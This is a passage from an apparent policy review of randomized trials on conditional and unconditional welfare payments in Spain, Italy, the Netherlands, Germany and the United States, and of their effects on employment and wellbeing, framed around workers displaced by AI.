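The activation plans did not make up for the fall in employment. Main recipients assigned to a plan were 4.3 percentage points less likely to work than those on cash alone. That gap could be due to chance, but its confidence interval runs from an 11-point fall to a 2-point rise, so any benefit must have been small. Part-time work was also 5.8 points lower with a plan, perhaps because the activities took up hours people could have worked.

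Recipients with a plan were 9 percentage points more likely than those on cash alone to have taken part in education or training, and 8.4 points more likely to be active in a local organisation. These gains are hard to interpret because people assigned to a plan were already more active before the trial began, and some may have counted the plan itself as education or community involvement. When Verlaat and colleagues left out the social enterprise programme, which included a lot of training, the education gain roughly halved. They found no clear gain in either activity when they compared all households selected for payments with the comparison group.

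The evidence on whether withdrawal rates affect employment is mixed. In the survey, main recipients who faced partial withdrawal were 3.1 points more likely to work than those who faced full withdrawal, a gap that could easily be chance. In social security records the gap was 6 points, which is harder to dismiss as chance. Verlaat and colleagues trust the records more because they don't depend on who answered a survey. Economists would expect a gap in this direction, but the survey gap is surprisingly small given such a large change in the reward for working.

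### Wellbeing and paperwork in Barcelona

The payments improved people's lives in other ways. Riutort and colleagues report that severe material deprivation fell, fewer people went to bed hungry, and families borrowed less from relatives and friends. Life satisfaction rose in every version of the programme, including cash alone, so this gain did not depend on an activation plan. The evidence for better sleep was weaker. The evaluation found no clear change in the risk of mental illness or in new diagnoses of anxiety and depression, whereas the Finnish survey had found improvements in both life satisfaction and mental health.

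Barcelona City Council's *Social incomes for the most vulnerable lead to greater satisfaction* (2021) also credits the payments with increasing community participation. The comparison by Verlaat and colleagues does not support so broad a claim. They found more participation only among people with an activation plan, and only relative to people on cash alone.

Households had to report changes in their income and membership every three months, and the city adjusted their payments to match. In the second year, it paid a quarter of the benefit in a local digital currency. The Young Foundation, a British research organisation that interviewed recipients, found that payments went up and down, that people had trouble getting the money as cash, and that they had to document everything they spent. It concluded that these problems made the programme less helpful. The documentation rule is arguably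 a conduct condition too, even for families who didn't have to attend anything. Dropping work-related duties doesn't remove the administrative burden if the benefit still depends on monthly income and the agency still checks how people spend it.

### Why the two trials disagree

| | Turin | Barcelona |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | €2,500–3,500 in total | About €490 a month for 23 months |
| When earnings rose | Grant stayed the same | Benefit fell by 25 to 100 percent of the increase |
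| Programme | Two short courses, mostly on work | Community activities or social enterprise |
| Attendance | A condition of most of the money | Compulsory for some, but apparently not enforced |
| Whose work changed | Men's | Mainly that of recipients with children, most of them probably women |

Differences in how the payments were designed can explain why cash alone had different results in Turin and Barcelona. Recipients in Turin kept the whole grant if they found a job, while some families in Barcelona gained nothing from taking a low-paid one. Barcelona's payments were also much larger and lasted longer, so more recipients could afford to stay at home. This explanation also fits Finland, where people kept the basic income when they found work and employment didn't fall.

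The Turin result is also too imprecise to rule out a substantial fall in employment among mothers. In the interviews, mothers in the cash-only group were 2 percentage points less likely to work than mothers in the comparison group, with an interval from about 8 points lower to about 4 points higher. A larger grant might have reduced their employment, as Barcelona's larger grant did among parents.

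The programmes had little in common beyond the label "activation". Turin's courses took about 20 hours and mostly taught people how to find a job. The plans that Verlaat and colleagues studied in Barcelona aimed to promote community life and cooperative business, and we have no strong reason to expect neighbourhood activities to lead to ordinary employment within two years. Barcelona's result is therefore weak evidence against job-search help. Later trials test that kind of help more directly.

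### Separating the duty from the service

Neither trial shows whether people need to be compelled to take part. Turin's course group was both offered training and required to attend it, while the cash-only group didn't know the courses existed. Aparicio Fenoll and Quaranta leave open whether the training would have worked without the requirement. Testing that would have taken a fourth group, given the same cash and offered the courses as an option.

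The content of the courses may have mattered. In the 2018 paper, Del Boca and colleagues found that the share of families with savings rose by 10 percentage points among those assigned to the budgeting course and by 6 points among those assigned to other courses. Families assigned to the parenting course, which included advice from doctors on nutrition, ate more fruit, while the others did not. The attendance rule was the same for everyone, so it can't explain these differences. However, the comparisons are between small subgroups, and effects on savings and fruit consumption may not carry over to employment.

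Barcelona tried to isolate the effect of compulsory attendance by requiring some recipients in the training and social enterprise plans to attend and letting others choose. According to Riutort and colleagues, 79 percent of those required to attend the training plan took part, against 72 percent of those who could choose. In the social enterprise plan, the figures were 79 and 39 percent. Compulsion therefore made little difference to attendance in the training plan, which included a paid job, but roughly doubled it in the social enterprise plan, where the reward was less obvious.

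However, Verlaat and colleagues saw signs that the city did not enforce the duty to attend, so they treated all the plans as voluntary. Riutort and colleagues report a clear fall in employment among recipients who were free to stay away and a less certain one among those told to attend. This difference is weak evidence that compulsion kept people in work, because an equally large fall would have been harder to detect in the compulsory group. That group was small, since the community plan was voluntary for everyone and the employment figures leave out the training plan. Its members also had to attend sessions on social enterprise, which is very different from having to look for work.

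Ruth, the call-centre worker, has a solid work record, so she may gain less than the Turin fathers did from help with writing a CV. If AI has also taken over the call-centre jobs she would have applied for, she may need help to change occupation, which 20 hours of meetings can't provide.

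## Dutch and German trials of lifting duties and sanctions

Whereas Turin and Barcelona added programmes to new cash payments, six Dutch cities used a lottery to exempt some existing welfare recipients from the duty to look for work. The exempted recipients worked about as much as the others, but the trials were too small to rule out a sizeable fall in employment. German evidence on sanctions covers far more people, though most of it isn't randomized. It suggests that the threat of losing benefits moves some people into work but somewhat lowers the quality of their jobs.

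### What the Dutch cities changed

The Participation Act has governed Dutch welfare since January 2015. Betkó, Spierings and colleagues (2023) report in *Fewer obligations for welfare recipients, more social and economic activities?* that recipients must look for work, accept any job they are offered and move house for one if necessary. They also need permission to study or volunteer, in case it interferes with their search, and they risk a fine if they don't comply.

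Between October 2017 and December 2019, the government let the six cities depart from these rules in three ways. They could exempt recipients from the duties to look for work and join activation programmes. They could offer extra guidance through more contact, such as a meeting with a caseworker every two weeks in Deventer. They could also let recipients keep more of their earnings. Recipients could normally keep 25 percent of their pay, up to about €200 a month, for at most six months. The trials generally raised the share to 50 percent, with the same €200 ceiling, and let it apply until the trial ended. Someone earning €400 a month could therefore keep €200, the same as someone earning €1,000, so the change mainly rewarded small jobs.

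The cities combined these changes differently, according to the national evaluation, *Evaluatie experimenten Participatiewet* (de Boer, Bolhaar and colleagues, 2020). Each city also had a comparison group that received the usual treatment.

| City | Participants | Groups given something different |
|---|---|---|
| Deventer | 364 | Exemption and earnings; the same plus an app; guidance and earnings |
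| Groningen | 890 | Exemption; guidance; earnings; free choice of the three |
| Nijmegen | 304 | Exemption and earnings; guidance and earnings |
| Tilburg | 780 | Exemption and earnings; guidance; guidance and earnings |
| Utrecht | 710 | Exemption; guidance; earnings |
| Wageningen | 410 | Exemption; guidance; earnings |

The Dutch government did not allow any city to combine exemption from duties with extra guidance, so, as in Turin, no group in these trials received extra help without duties. The closest was Nijmegen's guidance group, which had to attend a monthly coaching session but did not have to seek work or train.

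De Boer and colleagues were willing to attribute the results to the changes in rules only for Deventer, Utrecht and Wageningen. In Nijmegen and Tilburg, the groups already differed noticeably in how much they worked before the trial began. In Groningen, people whom the city invited and then treated as usual had different results from similar people it never invited, so the invitation itself may have changed their behaviour. Deventer also gave its exempted groups better terms on earnings, and fewer than a quarter of the people it invited took part.

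Utrecht and Wageningen ran the cleanest tests so far of a duty's effect, because their exempted groups had the same benefit and withdrawal rate as the comparison group. But the two cities exempted only about 280 people in total, assuming each city's groups were equal in size.

### Work during and after the trials

De Boer and colleagues counted how many people worked more than 12 hours a week and how many more than 27. At the minimum wage, 27 hours pays about as much as a single person's benefit, so working more than that roughly corresponds to leaving welfare. Exemption had no statistically significant effect on either measure in any city.

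The other two changes raised employment only in Utrecht, and only at the lower threshold. After 16 months, 20 percent of the guidance group and 19 percent of the earnings group worked more than 12 hours a week, against 12 percent of the comparison group.

*Vervolgonderzoek experimenten Participatiewet* (Verlaat and Zulkarnain, 2022) followed the same people until September 2021, 21 months after the trials ended. By then, 24 percent of Utrecht's exempted group worked more than 12 hours a week, against 15 percent of the comparison group. At the higher threshold, the figures were 13 and 8 percent. Exemption still had no significant effect in Deventer or Wageningen.

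Verlaat and Zulkarnain offer two explanations for the Utrecht result, with opposite lessons for policy. The exemption may have made people more self-reliant, or the return of the duties may have pushed them into work. The return of the duties would explain why the exempted group caught up, but it less easily explains why they overtook people who had had the duties all along. The result may also be due to chance. Utrecht's guidance group was also ahead, at 22 percent, and all of the city's groups shared one comparison group. If the comparison group contained more people with poor prospects, all the changes tested would look effective. The pandemic also disrupted the follow-up period.

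In Wageningen, only 12 percent of the people who had been allowed to keep more of their earnings worked more than 27 hours a week afterwards, against 21 percent of the comparison group. They may have looked for part-time jobs because the trial rewarded those, and then got stuck in them. Each group had only about 100 people, though, so the gap comes to about nine people.

### How much harm the trials could have missed

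De Boer and colleagues conclude that exemption has no negative effect on finding work, but warn that their estimates are imprecise. The warning deserves more weight than the conclusion. If exemption had halved the share of people working more than 12 hours a week in Utrecht, from 12 to 6 percent, the fall would have been statistically significant only about half the time, given about 178 people in each group.

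The estimates suggested that exemption reduced work in every city except Utrecht, though only Nijmegen's came close to statistical significance. If exemption made no difference, at least five of the six estimates would still be negative about one time in nine. The results are therefore weak evidence that exemption reduces work, especially since three of the cities had flawed comparisons, but they are also little evidence that duties have no effect.

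De Boer and colleagues suspect that for some participants the exemption differed only slightly from usual treatment, presumably because the city had been asking little of them. Finland had a similar problem, since many people on the basic income carried on as before. These results are therefore most informative about dropping duties that an agency enforces lightly. Like the Finnish results, they would apply to Ruth, the call-centre worker, only after her insurance ran out.

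### Unpaid activity in Nijmegen

People who don't have to look for work might use the time for other useful things. Betkó and colleagues asked participants in Nijmegen how many hours a week they spent volunteering, caring for someone outside their home, studying or setting up a business. The average before the trial was 6.8 hours. Two years later, the exempted group had gained 2.1 hours relative to the comparison group, and the coached group 2.9 hours. Either difference could easily be due to chance. The extra activity did not seem to reduce job search or employment.

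Some subgroups gained more. Coached participants aged 50 and over gained 7.2 hours relative to the comparison group, and coached participants born abroad gained 7.4, both statistically significant. Exempted participants born abroad gained 8.1 hours, but that estimate was less certain. Exemption also increased hours for people with poor mental health, by about 11 among those with the lowest scores.

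Betkó and colleagues had reason to expect most of these patterns from interviews and participants' comments. Older people and migrants often thought that employers wouldn't hire them, so they had more reason to try something else. But the analysis covered only 163 people, about 41 of them born abroad, or roughly 14 per group. They also tested several other subgroups and found nothing for parents or the better educated. The idea that exemption suits people with little chance of a job is sensible, and it could matter if AI leaves more people in that position, but it needs to be tested in a larger trial.

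### A promise to repay sanctions

The German study HartzPlus left the duties in place but removed the financial penalty for breaking them by compensating participants who were sanctioned. Sanktionsfrei, a group that campaigns against benefit sanctions, commissioned the study and paid the compensation. The German broadcaster DW reported at the launch that the group wanted "to prove its point".

*Die Auswirkungen von Hartz-IV-Sanktionen* (Tobsch, Holtmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a German trial for people who were on Hartz IV, the means-tested benefit then paid to jobseekers, or expected to be. About 4,500 people applied, and a lottery picked 585. Sanktionsfrei promised 254 of them that for three years it would replace any money they lost to a sanction, and made no such promise to the other 331. Participants received seven online questionnaires between February 2019 and autumn 2021.

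The promise had no reliable effect on wellbeing. Protected participants reported fewer negative feelings in the second survey, but the difference soon disappeared. Once Tobsch and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other background factors, the groups did not differ significantly in positive or negative feelings, stress or social support. Participants who were on Hartz IV at the time of a survey felt less socially integrated than those who were not, with or without protection.

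Protected participants don't seem to have started ignoring the rules. By the end, 54 percent of those who had been on Hartz IV had received at least one sanction, compared with 47 percent of the comparison group, but the gap was already 7 points before the study.

In the last survey, however, 36 percent of the protected group had a job, compared with 46 percent of the comparison group. With about 130 people in each group, this gap could be due to chance. It could also reflect who stopped answering. Of the people who answered the first survey, half of the protected group answered all seven, but only 37 percent of the comparison group did. The early surveys didn't include a question about employment, so nobody can check whether the gap was there from the start.

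HartzPlus was a weak test for other reasons too. In the surveys that asked about current or recent sanctions, only 4 to 14 percent of either group reported one, so at any one time most protected people were receiving only reassurance, not money. The authorities also suspended sanctions for part of the pandemic. The volunteers weren't typical either, as 3 percent were foreign nationals, compared with 36 percent of all Hartz IV recipients.

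Tobsch and colleagues suggest that a sanction may still feel like a punishment when someone else repays the money. They also interviewed 16 participants, some of whom described sanctions as paralysing and isolating. Those accounts may well be true, but the survey showed no sign that a promise of repayment prevents the harm. A campaign group had good reason to hope for an effect, so bias on its part is unlikely to explain the lack of one. The result also fits the view of Hämäläinen and colleagues that higher income was the main reason for better mental health in Finland, since few people in HartzPlus got extra money.

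### What happens after a sanction

Most German research on sanctions uses administrative records. The IAB, the research institute of Germany's employment agency, reviewed studies that nearly all predate 2019 and found that people who receive a sanction enter work sooner. However, Böckler Impuls (2024) describes a study by Markus Wolf, a social scientist at the institute, in which sanctions made people more likely to find work in the short run but reduced job stability and income overall.

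The effect of a sanction seems to depend on the reason for it. *Leistungsminderungen bei Pflichtverletzungen nach dem SGB II* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), covers the same literature. It cites one study that found worse long-term employment after sanctions for breaches such as refusing a job, which tend to be more serious than missing an appointment. But missed appointments accounted for about 86 percent of benefit cuts in the year to April 2024. Some recipients also said that a sanction had worsened their mental health, destroyed their trust in the caseworker or led them to break off contact with the job centre. These are self-reports without a comparison group, but a job centre can't help people find work if it has lost contact with them.

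None of these studies assigned sanctions at random, and people who receive one differ from people who don't. Someone who misses appointments may be ill or may already have found informal work, and researchers can rarely adjust for either because such details are seldom in the records. The law also changed in November 2019, when the Constitutional Court ruled that cutting off the whole benefit, including rent, was generally disproportionate. It still allowed a full cut when someone wilfully refuses a suitable job that would support them.

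### The threat behind the sanction

Even a perfect comparison between people with and without a sanction would miss much of the effect of sanctions, because a recipient who fears losing money may apply for more jobs and never be sanctioned. The German labour ministry, BMAS (2024), cites advice from the IAB that the threat of sanctions influences more people than the sanctions themselves.

Two hypothetical towns are identical, with 1,000 recipients each. In the town without sanctions, 100 people find work within six months. In the other town, the threat of sanctions alone raises everyone's chance of finding work from 10 to 13 percent. The agency sanctions 100 people, whose chance rises further, to 18 percent. There, 117 of the 900 unsanctioned people and 18 of the 100 sanctioned people find work, for a total of 135.

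The sanctions policy has therefore put 35 more people into work, 30 of them because of the threat. A researcher who compares the two groups inside the second town finds a gap of 5 percentage points, or 5 jobs among the 100 people sanctioned, and misses the 30 jobs that came from the threat. The comparison also misses any harm the threat does to the 900 people who weren't sanctioned, such as anxiety or a hasty choice of job.

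Comparing strict and lenient agencies avoids part of this problem, because a strict agency threatens all its claimants with sanctions. An older German study, *Intensifying the use of benefit sanctions*, used differences in policy across 439 welfare agencies and found that stricter use of sanctions would be quite effective at moving people into work. Its method attributes the whole difference between agencies to the sanctions they impose. In the example of the two towns, this method would divide 35 extra jobs by 100 sanctions and give an effect of 35 percentage points per sanction on a person's chance of work, when the true effect is 5. Strict agencies may also differ in other ways, such as having better counsellors.

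Wolf (2024), in *Ex-ante-Effekte von Sanktionen in der Grundsicherung*, used records of individual recipients to study the threat of sanctions. According to Aussiedlerbote's *The possibility of sanctions for beneficiaries of basic insurance*, a news report on the study, recipients at higher risk of sanction entered work faster. Once the risk reached 10 to 20 percent, raising it further did little to speed this up, and people more often took low-quality, low-paid jobs. This suggests that a moderate threat can achieve most of the benefit. But the data come from 2012 and 2013, when penalties were much harsher, and the risk was not randomly assigned.

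A temporary moratorium on sanctions in 2022 weakened the threat for recipients across the country. In *The dovish turnaround*, Weber estimates that the moratorium reduced the number of people finding jobs by 4 percent, and that the more generous basic benefit that followed reduced it by almost 6 percent. This isn't a randomized comparison either, since Weber had to estimate what would have happened without the changes. In an earlier version of the paper (2024), Weber attributes more of the recent weakness in job finding to other causes.

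The Dutch trials made the right comparison because they removed the threat by lottery, but they had far too few participants to detect an effect as small as 4 percent. If exemption reduced the share of people working in Utrecht by that proportion, from 12 to about 11.5 percent, a trial would need roughly 70,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

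## Monthly cash without conditions in the United States and Germany

The Dutch and German trials changed the rules of a benefit that people already received. A large American trial and a small German one instead gave people unconditional monthly payments for three years and compared them with people who got almost nothing. The results therefore show how much people cut back on work when they have more income, not the effect of conduct conditions. They still bear on the choice between conditional and unconditional support, because they indicate how large a fall in work such conditions would have to prevent.

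### A thousand dollars a month

From November 2020 to October 2023, two non-profit organisations in Illinois and Texas paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 people chosen by lottery and $50 a month to 2,000 others. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments through OpenResearch, a research organisation. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wanted the study because he thought some form of basic income might be necessary as AI replaces workers. The organisers recruited adults aged 21 to 40 with low household incomes, without seeking out people who had lost work to AI. Household income averaged about $29,900 a year, so the larger payment raised it by roughly 40 percent. At the start, 58 percent of participants had a job, 57 percent lived with children and one in five had a bachelor's degree.

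The payment stayed the same whatever people earned, and they paid no tax on it. A few participants in Texas may have lost food assistance, but otherwise the payment barely changed how much people gained from working. This makes the experiment close to a pure test of the income effect. The experiments in Finland and Barcelona were not, because their payments also changed how much people gained from a job.

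The recruitment letters offered "$50 or more" a month, so that people who ended up with $50 would not feel cheated. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report in *Does Income Affect Health?* that about 1.1 million letters drew about 39,000 replies, so participants may differ from their neighbours in ways nobody measured. About 96 percent of participants answered the last main survey, a far higher share than in Finland.

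### How much less people worked

The main employment results come from *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026).

| Outcome | Group on $50 | Effect of $1,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| In work | 63% | −4.1 points |
| Hours worked a week | 30.3 | −1.3 |
| Hours of participant and partner combined | 40.7 | −2.5 |
| Own yearly income, without the payments | $33,500 | −$1,800 |
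| Average spell out of work | 7.8 months | +0.8 months |

Vivalt and colleagues' preferred estimate is a fall in employment of 4.1 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.8 to 7.4. It combines surveys, which alone give a fall of 2.3 points, with employers' reports to state agencies, which alone give 6.6. The employers' reports miss some contract and gig work, so they would exaggerate the fall if recipients had switched to such jobs, but Vivalt and colleagues found no sign of a switch. Accounts based on the July 2024 version of the paper give a fall of 2.0 points.

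Partners also worked less. The combined hours of participants and their partners fell by 2.5 a week, about twice the fall in participants' own hours. Since only a third of participants lived with a partner at the start, the average partner must have cut back by more than the average participant, perhaps by three hours. Vivalt and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the result is not statistically significant after their correction for testing many outcomes. In *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics*, Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues (2026) found limited changes in who makes decisions and who does what at home.

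Recipients got $950 a month more than the comparison group, or $11,400 a year. Vivalt and colleagues estimate that household income from other sources, which is mostly earnings, fell by about $3,200 a year. That is a drop of about 28 cents for each extra dollar received.

$3,200 ÷ $11,400 = 0.28

For every dollar of cash, other household income fell by 28 cents, leaving the household 72 cents better off. The participant's own income accounted for 16 cents of that drop.

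The $3,200 estimate is partly a judgement. When interviewers asked for a single figure for household income, the answers implied a fall of $4,300, or 38 cents per dollar. The equivalent question about personal income had shown a larger fall than more detailed questions and official records did, so Vivalt and colleagues scaled the household figure down in the same proportion. This adjustment seems reasonable, but interviewers did not ask for a breakdown of other household members' income that could confirm it.

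The effects on work grew over most of the three years, then began to shrink near the end as participants searched more for jobs. After the last payment, recipients' employment and wages were still lower in official records, but the gap was smaller than before and could be due to chance.

### Search, better jobs and training

Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients of unconditional cash spent most of the hours they gained on leisure. They could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or job search, although supporters of unconditional cash often argue that people will use the time well.

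Recipients were more likely than the comparison group to have applied for a job recently, but they sent fewer applications, about 4.7 in three months instead of 5.5. They might have been searching half-heartedly or choosing more carefully. If they were choosing more carefully, it didn't get them better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues asked about wages, benefits, training, shift patterns and treatment by the boss, and found no improvement. They can rule out a pay gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Barcelona's recipients didn't get better jobs either, so two sizeable trials now count against the hope that security leads to a better match.

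The evidence on education is less discouraging, but thin. Recipients did not complete more degrees overall. Those in their twenties may have studied a little more, which would partly explain why they worked less, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell. Recipients were also more interested in starting a business and more willing to take financial risks, but they were not reliably more likely to start one. An increase of up to 2.5 percentage points remains possible. The businesses people described were small, such as printing T-shirts or running a vending machine.

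### Mental health improved for a year

In the first year, recipients were more satisfied with their lives than the comparison group, reported less stress and psychological distress, and had less trouble affording food. By the second year the gains in wellbeing were too small to distinguish from zero, and by the third recipients reported slightly more stress than the comparison group, though that could be chance. Over the whole period, Miller and colleagues can rule out an average improvement in mental health of more than 0.03 standard deviations, a tiny fraction of the typical spread in people's scores.

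Miller and colleagues found no improvement in physical health either, in survey answers or blood samples. Recipients did use more medical care. The share who visited an emergency department in a year rose by 2.6 percentage points, and more people saw a dentist. Recipients were also more likely to report a disability that limited their work, perhaps because doctors had diagnosed a problem, but this difference was no longer clear by the last survey.

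Nobody knows why the early gains faded. Miller and colleagues suggest that recipients had taken on higher rents and debts that became hard to pay, that relatives may have asked for a share, or that people dreaded the end of the payments. The first year also coincided with the worst of the pandemic, when an extra $1,000 may have relieved more worry than in normal times. Gains do not always fade. *Improvements in stress and sleep following 24-months of Guaranteed Income* (2026), on a randomized trial among Black women in Georgia, reports lower mental distress among recipients after both one and two years. Still, the OpenResearch result suggests that trials that stop after a year can miss later fading.

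### Smaller pilots and the experiments of the 1970s

Americans have run many other cash pilots, and people on both sides of the argument cite them. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted at least 122 between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 that were randomized and published employment results, the cash raised employment by 0.8 percentage points on average. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo drawing on more than 40 pilots, concludes that cash strengthens employment.

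The OpenResearch trial deserves more weight than that average. Only four of the 30 pilots had 500 or more recipients, and in a small pilot, chance can move the employment figure by several points. The memo also mixes randomized trials with weaker comparisons and participants' own accounts. Some of the difference may still be real, because most pilots paid less or for a shorter time, and small or brief payments could plausibly have little effect on how much people work. Vivalt and colleagues mention two randomized trials that found no clear effect on employment, one paying $333 a month to new mothers and one paying $400 a month for under a year.

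Between 1968 and 1980 the American government ran four large randomized trials of a negative income tax, a payment that is largest for people with no income and shrinks as they earn. Vivalt and colleagues list the trials' faults, which include errors in random assignment, uneven dropout and systematic misreporting of income. Families in the program received less if they reported earning more, so they had a reason to hide wages that the comparison group did not. Recipients could therefore appear to work less than they really did. Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What did we learn from the North American income maintenance experiments?*, found that the recipient and comparison groups in Gary and Seattle were not properly comparable. For New Jersey, Denver and the Canadian province of Manitoba, they estimate much larger falls in work than economists usually cite. The OpenResearch payments did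 not depend on earnings, so participants had little to gain from hiding a job, and official records showed a bigger fall in their employment than the surveys did.

### Germany's basic income pilot

The German pilot paid €1,200 a month for three years to single people on low to middle incomes. DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* reports 122 recipients, a start in spring 2021, and funding from about 140,000 private donors. Many donors presumably hoped for a favourable result, but Kasy (2025), one of the evaluators, states that the team took no payment for the evaluation and publishes independently.

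In *Basic Income and Labor Supply*, Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025) used official records and surveys and found no effect on employment. Recipients who had jobs were no more likely to leave them, and those without jobs were no slower to find one. Recipients shifted slightly towards part-time work, though this could be due to chance, and slightly more of them enrolled in training or education.

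With 122 recipients, the finding of "no effect" is imprecise. If 85 percent of the comparison group had jobs, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of at least 6 percentage points either way, so a fall as large as the American one could easily go undetected. Taking account of who worked before the pilot would narrow the margin, but probably not enough to rule out a fall of 4 points.

The shift to part-time work may also have been larger than it sounds. Bernhard and colleagues calculate that it reduced government revenue by about 7.5 percent of the transfer, or €90 a month for each recipient. If taxes and social contributions take about half of each extra euro that a single German earns, this corresponds to about 15 cents of lost earnings per euro transferred. American participants lost 16 cents of their own income per dollar transferred. This is a rough conversion of an uncertain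 estimate, but it suggests that participants in the two trials may have responded similarly, and that only the American trial was big enough to detect the response.

The mental health results are harder to reconcile. DIW Berlin published the German findings under a title that translates as "no withdrawal from the labour market, but better mental health". A simple comparison with 122 recipients can reliably detect only gains of about a fifth of a standard deviation or more. That threshold is twice the first-year fall in stress in the American trial, and many times the largest average gain over three years that Miller and colleagues consider possible. Small trials that find an effect tend to overstate it, so the true German gain may be smaller than reported, but it would have to be much smaller to match the American result.

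In *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) studied mental health and agency (people's sense of control over their own lives) in the German pilot. Having no caseworker to satisfy could plausibly strengthen that sense of control, as could having money in the bank. Because all the pilot's payments were unconditional, its results can't separate these two effects.

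### Why the countries may differ

Some of the difference between the trials could be real. The German participants lived alone, so they had no partner who could also work less. In the American trial, almost half of the fall in household income came from other household members. More than half of the American participants lived with children, who give parents a reason to want time at home and also use up money quickly.

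The Americans were also poorer and less securely employed, with four in ten out of work at the start. Someone without a job can respond to cash by waiting longer to take one, which is easier than quitting a job. National benefits may also matter. A German who loses work can usually fall back on a means-tested benefit that covers rent, so €1,200 a month makes less difference to whether that person can turn down a job. An American without children may have very little to fall back on, so $1,000 a month can make waiting possible.

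Health cover may also help explain the difference, since 29 percent of the American participants were uninsured when the trial began. They had to weigh medical bills and insurance premiums against other uses of the extra cash. None of these explanations has been tested, and the German sample is so small that the difference may be due to chance.

### What carries over to a laid-off professional

Suppose Ruth's insurer also lays off Daniel, a 48-year-old actuary who earned 8,000 a month. He is older than anyone in the American trial and had a much higher income. The subgroup results conflict on how he might respond. Participants with a degree did not reduce their wage earnings, and older participants cut back less than those in their twenties. But people whose income had been above the poverty line cut back more than the poorest did. Vivalt and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory,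 and even the richest households in the trial had incomes far below Daniel's old salary.

The trials added cash to whatever people were already living on, whereas 1,000 a month would replace an eighth of Daniel's lost wage. He would still be 7,000 a month short and have a strong reason to look for work. A benefit that replaced most of his old pay would have a much stronger income effect, and neither trial tested payments close to that level. The wellbeing gains also may not fade for him as they did in the research. People may get used to an extra $1,000, but someone who would otherwise miss a mortgage payment might keep noticing the money for as long as it comes.

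Most benefits for displaced workers also end when they find a job, which adds a substitution effect that the OpenResearch payments lacked. Vivalt and colleagues suggest this is partly why the extra 0.8 months out of work is small compared with what studies of longer unemployment insurance would predict. The larger fall in work in Barcelona, where payments shrank as income rose, fits the same explanation. Paying people only if they work can raise employment. Vivalt and colleagues cite Paycheck Plus, which topped up the pay of low earners without dependent children and raised employment by 2 to 3 percentage points in New York. The increase in Atlanta was only about 1 point and could be due to chance.

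Daniel would also need to know how long the payments will last. Participants spent nearly all of the money as it came, or used it to work less. A standard economic theory predicts that people who expect three years of payments will instead spread them over their whole lives, saving about 90 percent and spending only about $95 a month more than the comparison group. A permanent payment might therefore change month-to-month behaviour less than the theory predicts. But participants looked harder for work as the last payment approached, and a permanent payment has no such deadline. It could also support decisions that three years of cash can't, such as retiring at 50. The Alaska dividend is permanent, but at about $1,600 a year it is too small to show the effects of a larger payment.

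The trial paid 1,000 people scattered across 19 counties that include Chicago and Dallas. When one of them turned down a job, the employer could hire somebody else, so total employment probably fell by less than the trial suggests. If a government paid everyone in a town where an insurer had closed its offices, employers might have to raise wages to fill jobs, shops would have more customers, and people might be less embarrassed to be out of work. The effects on health could also differ. Milbank Memorial Fund's *Money for Nothing* suggests that the Manitoba experiment had a more visible effect on hospital stays because a whole community received support at once.

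## Job-search rules for the insured unemployed

Most people in the trials described so far were poor or had been out of work for a long time. American states have also run randomized trials on people who had lost a job only weeks earlier and were claiming unemployment insurance, as Ruth would be just after her insurer replaced her. Enforcing a duty to search for work, or to attend a meeting about it, usually shortened their time on benefit by half a week to three weeks. Employment often rose by less than claims fell, because some people who stopped claiming had not found a job.

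### From the claim to the penalty

Once the agency has accepted Ruth's claim, she must certify every week or two that she is still able to work, available and looking. Many states also set how many employers she must contact. In Maryland she would log each contact online, where the Maryland Department of Labor asks for the employer's address, the name and title of the person she contacted, the job title and her level of interest in the job.

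Ruth must also accept any offer of "suitable work". Lachowska, Meral and Woodbury explain in *The Effects of Eliminating the Work Search Requirement on Job Match Quality* that claimants generally don't have to take jobs that don't fit their training and experience. She could probably refuse a roofing job, but not a similar job at another call centre. The agency may call her to an interview to check her contacts, and it can stop her benefit if she doesn't attend or hasn't been searching. Workers whose employer has given them a return date are usually exempt.

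Job-search rules could shorten claims in three ways. Some people may stop claiming as soon as the agency tells them to attend something. The checks may make others search harder. Those who attend may get help that leads them to a job sooner, or to a better one. The trials differ in which of these effects they can isolate.

### Checking whether people search

Between July 1986 and August 1987, the employment office in Tacoma, Washington, assigned claimants to different rules by the last digit of their Social Security numbers. Under the standard rule, people had to contact three employers a week and be ready to prove it at an interview about three months into the claim. Staff told another group to look for work but did not check whether they did, and their benefit kept arriving by post until they phoned to say they had found a job or stopped looking.

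Lachowska and colleagues followed 4,218 of these claimants for nine years. People on the honour system received $451 more and claimed for 3.3 weeks longer than the others, who averaged 14.2 weeks. The honour-system group was also 3 percentage points less likely to be employed in the first quarter after the claim. But over the nine years, the rule made no reliable difference to earnings or hours for claimants as a whole.

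The drop in work is far too small to explain the extra time on benefit. Three extra weeks without a full-time job would mean about 130 fewer hours of work, but people on the honour system worked only an estimated 29 fewer hours in the first year, and the true drop is unlikely to be more than about 70. Lachowska and colleagues suspect that some people went back to work and kept collecting the benefit. The standard rule may also have led some people to stop claiming while they were still out of work.

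The automatic payments probably account for much of the effect. When Maryland stopped requiring some claimants to report employer contacts in 1994, it still made them confirm every week that they were jobless and searching. *Lessons Learned from Public Workforce Program Experiments* (Wandner 2017) reports that their time on benefit rose by only 0.4 weeks. The two states may have differed in other ways, but having to declare yourself unemployed each week seems to matter more than having to list employers.

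Maryland also tested three stricter rules. It compared each group with claimants who had to report two contacts a week.

| Rule in Maryland | Change in weeks on benefit |
|---|---|
| Four contacts a week | −0.7 |
| Two contacts, with a warning that the office would verify them | −0.9 |
| Two contacts and a four-day job-search workshop | −0.6 |
| Two contacts, with no need to report them | +0.4 |

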